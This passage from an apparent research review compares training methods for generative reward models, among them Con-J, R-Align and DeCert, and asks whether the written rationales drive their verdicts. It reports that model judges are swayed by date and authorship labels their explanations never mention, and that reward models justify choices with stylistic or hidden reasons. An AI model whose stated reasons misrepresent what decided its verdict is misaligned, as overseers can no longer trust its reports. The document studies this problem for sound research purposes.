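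Imitating human critiques has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained models on 12,000 critiques as a baseline for EnGRICH. This lowered Qwen's average accuracy from 62.9% to 61.4% and raised Gemma's from 63.1% to 65.2%. Both models did worse than with outcome-only training.

Ye and colleagues also argue that rationales protect a model from biased labels. They write the loss as

−ln p(verdict | x) − ln p(rationale | x),

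where x is the prompt with both responses. A bias in the labels acts directly on the first term only. The second term pushes the model toward features that help it explain its choice, so the bias should have less influence on the verdict.

Con-J writes the rationale first, so the first term of the loss should be −ln p(verdict | x, rationale). As in other models that explain first, the rationale nearly determines the verdict, so training mostly changes the rationale, and the labels determine which rationales the model learns from. If the labels favor padded answers, many of the selected rationales will praise padded answers. Any protection against this has to come from the model's tendency, before training, to give sound reasons.

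### Separating the rationales from the format

Con-J differs from a scalar reward model in two ways that could each reduce bias. It writes rationales, and it keeps the language model's original output layer, which a scalar model replaces with a randomly initialized one. To separate the two effects, Ye and colleagues compared Con-J with a scalar model and with a version of Con-J that gave only a verdict.

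The researchers planted biases in math data where the preferred answer was always correct and the rejected answer always wrong. For the format bias, GPT-4o rewrote the correct answers in everyday language and the wrong ones in formal mathematical language. For the verbosity bias, GPT-4o restated the correct answer without adding information, and the researchers appended the restatement to the original. The dose was the share of training pairs that contained the bias. They tested on an unmodified set and on an adversarial set in which the bias favored the wrong answers.

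Con-J did better than the scalar model after training on biased data. On the adversarial test, it also clearly beat the version without rationales, but only at doses above 0.2 for format bias and 0.33 for verbosity bias. At lower doses, any lead over the scalar model probably came from Con-J's generative format. On unmodified pairs, Con-J did about equally well with and without rationales.

The verbosity threshold is high compared with the length bias in real preference data. If the unmodified training pairs favored neither length, a dose of 0.33 would mean that the longer answer won 0.33 + 0.67/2 ≈ 67% of the pairs. In Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, it won at most 63%. Ludan and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers, where explanations helped against strong cues but not weak ones. Math is also a favorable case, because a model can often check the working, so its rationale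 can discuss correctness instead of style.

### R-Align and spurious correctness

In February 2026, Lai and colleagues published R-Align, which does check the rationales. They first compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but when a policy was trained with RRM-32B, its average score on other benchmarks collapsed while its reward rose steadily.

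The two reward models differed much more in their reasons. Lai and colleagues define spurious correctness as the share of a model's correct verdicts whose rationale does not match a reference rationale. On HelpSteer3, this share was 59.0% for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. In an illustrative example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the reward model rightly prefers the more comforting response, but only because it has a bulleted list.

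A combined score gives the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale are right, which equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). For Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3, this is 0.741 × 0.600 ≈ 44.5%.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales. Most of the training data had only preference labels, so Gemini saw the label and explained why the preferred response was better. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' reviews into one rationale, with instructions to treat their findings as fact. During training, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the reward model had identified the decisive points in the reference. The reward was 1 if both the verdict and the rationale passed, and 0 otherwise. This resembles the Qwen team's reward for rationale consistency, except that a rationale passes or fails as a whole.

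The table gives results on HelpSteer3 in percent. The last column shows the average score across eight benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with each reward model. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

| Reward model | Training | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Combined score | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
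| Qwen3-8B | R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Outcome-only training improved the larger model's verdicts but made its reasons worse. It changed neither much for the smaller model on this benchmark. R-Align reduced spurious correctness in both models, and policies trained with R-Align reward models scored about two points higher on average than those trained with outcome-only reward models.

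Lai and colleagues report that the combined score on HelpSteer3 correlated with policy performance at 0.95, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. The analysis appears to cover only seven reward models, the six in the table and RRM-32B. Among the six in the table, the correlations are 0.90 for the combined score and 0.81 for accuracy. Most of the combined score's apparent advantage therefore depends on RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but whose policy collapsed. One failure like this is a good reason to look at rationales, but it doesn't show how well the combined score predicts policy performance in general.

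### How far the R-Align results go

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and, in the benchmark, also judged which rationales matched them. It had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and 1.6% on another benchmark, PPE-Preference, compared with 11.7% and 6.9% for GPT-5 with thinking. Yet Gemini was less accurate than GPT-5 on PPE-Preference (62.7% against 64.7%), so a low rate may partly reflect how closely a model's rationales resemble Gemini's.

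Lai and colleagues reply that strong models from several companies have low rates, which suggests that good preference data usually allow only one main reason. This is somewhat reassuring. They also had people check 53 of the benchmark decisions, and Gemini agreed closely with them (F1 of 0.90). But this check tested whether Gemini could tell if two rationales matched, and a match with a bad reference would still count as a success.

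Gemini's instructions were to support the given label and, if it found no important difference, to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the choice. This makes bad references likely for some pairs. If annotators preferred the padded kettle answer, Gemini could write that it was easier to follow. R-Align would then reward the reward model only if it chose the padded answer and gave the same reason. The method discourages style-based reasons only when the reference gives a different reason.

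The policy training also included a length control. A response automatically lost if it was more than 60% longer than a short comparison answer from another model, with the limit falling to 40% for long comparison answers. The control applied to every reward model, so they were compared fairly, but the results can't show whether R-Align would have prevented padding without it. The control also means that runaway length can't explain RRM-32B's failure.

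Training with the 8-billion-parameter R-Align reward model lowered the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 32.0 to 26.9. Training with the outcome-only reward model lowered it only to 30.3. The R-Align policy still had the higher average because it did better in math, coding and two tests of open-ended conversation. That average hides the loss in instruction following, which is easier to check than conversation. With the 14-billion-parameter models, both policies scored 31.6 on IFBench.

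### Checking a reason without a reference

A sound rationale can differ from the reference, and one that resembles the reference can contain a false claim, so Sun, Bai and colleagues check each rationale directly in *Judging the Justification* (October 2026). Their method, DeCert, gives each rationale three scores between 0 and 1.

Soundness measures whether the rationale's claims are true and its conclusions follow from them. Coverage measures how many of the important differences between the responses are addressed in the rationale. A language model lists those differences without seeing the rationale or the verdict. Decision support measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

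For decision support, each criterion k has a weight ωₖ, and the weights sum to 1. A comparison dₖ runs from −1 (response B is better) to +1 (response A is better). When a rationale leaves a criterion open, DeCert assumes the least favorable value for the verdict. If the rationale settles a set V of criteria and the verdict is A, the margin is

B = Σ ωₖdₖ (over k in V) − Σ ωₖ (over k not in V),

and the score is (1 + B)/2. For science questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, instruction following 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. A rationale that shows only that A is more correct gets a margin of 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and a score of 0.40. Showing that A also follows the instructions better raises the score to 0.65. Showing only that A is clearer gives 0.15, so a purely stylistic reason earns very little.

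The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one low score lowers it substantially even when the other two are high. One example asks how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Response A correctly gives about 6.6 hours, and response B says about five minutes. Two judgments chose A. One identified B's conversion error and scored 0.98. The other called B's five minutes factually correct but preferred A's presentation, and scored 0.49.

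Sun and colleagues took about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and used the preference labels but not the human critiques. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B wrote eight judgments for each pair, and the reward models learned to prefer the better judgments. When all eight verdicts were right, the reward models learned to prefer the best rationale to the worst. The table gives accuracy in percent. A JudgeBench pair counts as correct only if the model judges it correctly with the responses in both orders.

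| Model | Training | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, chat only | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Outcome-only | 63.3 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeCert | 67.0 | 69.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome-only | 73.5 | 73.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeCert | 76.2 | 77.8 | 52.0 |

DeCert beat outcome-only training on both models, but the RM-Bench scores again average over all style pairings, so they don't show whether reliance on style fell.

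It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the content of the rationales. For Llama, adding the pairs in which both verdicts were right raised accuracy in both orders on RM-Bench from 46.7% to 52.9%. But those pairs were extra training data, and no control ranked the same judgments at random. When the team combined the three scores with an ordinary average instead of a cube root, accuracy was only 43.0%, lower than without the extra pairs. Yet in a separate test with deliberately damaged rationales, the two ways of combining the scores detected the damage almost equally well, catching fabricated evidence, for example, 86.5% and 89.5% of the time. That such a small change affected accuracy so much suggests that the results are fragile.

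DeCert provides direct evidence about one spurious feature, the order of the responses. On HelpSteer3, the untrained Llama chose the same response after the order was swapped in 61.2% of pairs, and the DeCert version did so in 74.2%. For Qwen, the figure rose from 67.9% to 81.4%. The training data contained no swapped copies, but the comparison is with untrained models, so ordinary preference training may account for part of the improvement.

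### Whether the writer matters

No experiment has trained two reward models on the same pairs, one with human reasons and the other with model-written reasons. The nearest comparison splits R-Align's results by the source of the references. On HelpSteer3, where Gemini wrote the references from human reviews, the 14-billion-parameter R-Align model's spurious correctness was 17.7 points lower than the outcome-only model's. On PPE-Preference, where Gemini had only labels, it was 18.8 points lower. The source made no visible difference to how well the model learned to match the references, but Gemini wrote the final text in both cases.

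DeCert brought its models' rationales closer to human reasons without training on any. Sun and colleagues used average precision to score one model's rationales against the specific points made by HelpSteer3's annotators. The score rose from 0.206 for the untrained model to 0.262 with DeCert. DeCert without the pairs in which all the verdicts were right scored 0.221. If a reward model can get closer to people's reasons just by making true and relevant claims, it must be able to learn some of what human critiques teach without them.

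Other parts seem harder to recover. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important differences for DeCert, found only 29% of the differences that people had annotated in 500 examples, and only 32% of the differences it listed matched a human one. GPT-4o found 30% of the annotated differences. People also overlook things, so these figures don't measure the models' errors. But they show that a model's list can be very different from one written by people, and a reward model trained on the model's list will learn different priorities.

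A reason that a model writes from a label also adds no information about the annotator. Gemini is given the prompt, the responses and the label. It can add its own knowledge, but it has no access to the annotator's reason for choosing. This matters little when one response has a calculation error. But for the kettle answers, only the annotator could say that they preferred one for its extra background.

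### Whether written reasons drive verdicts

Training on better reasons can reduce reliance on a shortcut only if the reasons affect the verdict. They usually do in one narrow sense, because most generative reward models write the reason before the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined the probabilities that language-model judges assigned to possible verdicts after writing their reasoning. It found that the reasoning had already determined the answer and the verdict only repeated it.

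Judges also often reach better verdicts when they reason first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges averaged 84.5 on a multilingual benchmark with a thinking stage and 75.6 without one. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges of images and text, found that thinking consistently helped models with 8 billion parameters but had little benefit at around 30 billion. It suggests that thinking may even amplify a larger judge's biases.

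Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, trained a judge to reason in numerical vectors instead of words. The vectors are compressed versions of written assessments, and the series is much shorter than the text it replaces. The judge still reads a list of criteria. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.0% on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for a judge that was trained on the same data but wrote its assessments.

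Yuan and colleagues then tested whether those vectors influence the verdict. Changing one criterion to favor a particular response raised the log-odds of choosing that response by an average of 4.58. When they restored the original criteria but kept the vectors from the changed run, the log-odds still rose by 2.75, which multiplies the odds by about 16. The intermediate steps therefore caused much of the change. This is good evidence that a judge can use its reasoning, but its readable reasons might still omit something that affected the verdict.

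Several experiments show that model judges are swayed by cues their explanations leave out. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers kept the responses the same but labeled one as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. On creative writing, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% toward the response labeled as newer, and Gemini's by 4%. Judges also favored responses labeled as written by a human over those labeled as written by a language model. Their explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found similar effects with more models and more kinds of label, although judges of factual answers occasionally acknowledged the cue.

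These results don't show whether the judges decided first and made up their reasons afterwards. The label could instead have made them notice more merits in the "new" story, and those merits could then have decided the verdict. The problem for reward models is much the same either way, because the shortcut affects the verdict and the stated reason doesn't mention it. Neither R-Align nor DeCert would reliably catch a model that looks for faults only in the shorter response. R-Align can reward the model for naming a fault that Gemini's reference also names, and DeCert can reward it for naming one that is real and important enough.

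Outcome-only training may also weaken the link between rationale and verdict. As Con-J trained on more data, GPT-4o rated its rationales as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one problem about soldiers building a 2,000-meter line, one of the two answers contained a subtraction error. Con-J chose the other answer, but its rationale called both results accurate and compared only their presentation, so something other than the written rationale must have contributed to the right choice. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise reports that outcome-only reinforcement learning leads reward models to justify verdicts they have already reached. It proposes training them on reference criteria and checking each judgment against the facts.

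Another approach is to collect the evidence before the judge can state a preference. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries with true, false or meaningless labels attached. The labels affected both the verdicts and the explanations. The effect was much smaller when judges first wrote notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes, which they could no longer edit. *RightDiff* (2026) uses a similar order in training. Its reward model finds the differences between two responses before it chooses criteria and gives a verdict.

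DeCert comes closer to testing whether the reasons follow the evidence. Sun and colleagues slightly edited 1,000 pairs to change an important fact about one response. The share of rationales with an updated assessment rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. The share that still contained a claim the edit had made false fell to 11.1% and 7.3%. The rationales evidently depended more on the responses' content, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show how the model reached its verdict.

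A stronger test would be to edit the rationale instead. Researchers could keep the two kettle answers unchanged, replace "B is more detailed" with "B says everything twice", and see whether the reward model changes its verdict. They would also have to lengthen one answer without improving it and see whether the reward model starts to find faults in the other. A reward model could pass the first test and fail the second, which would mean that its verdict follows from its rationale but the rationale itself depends on length.
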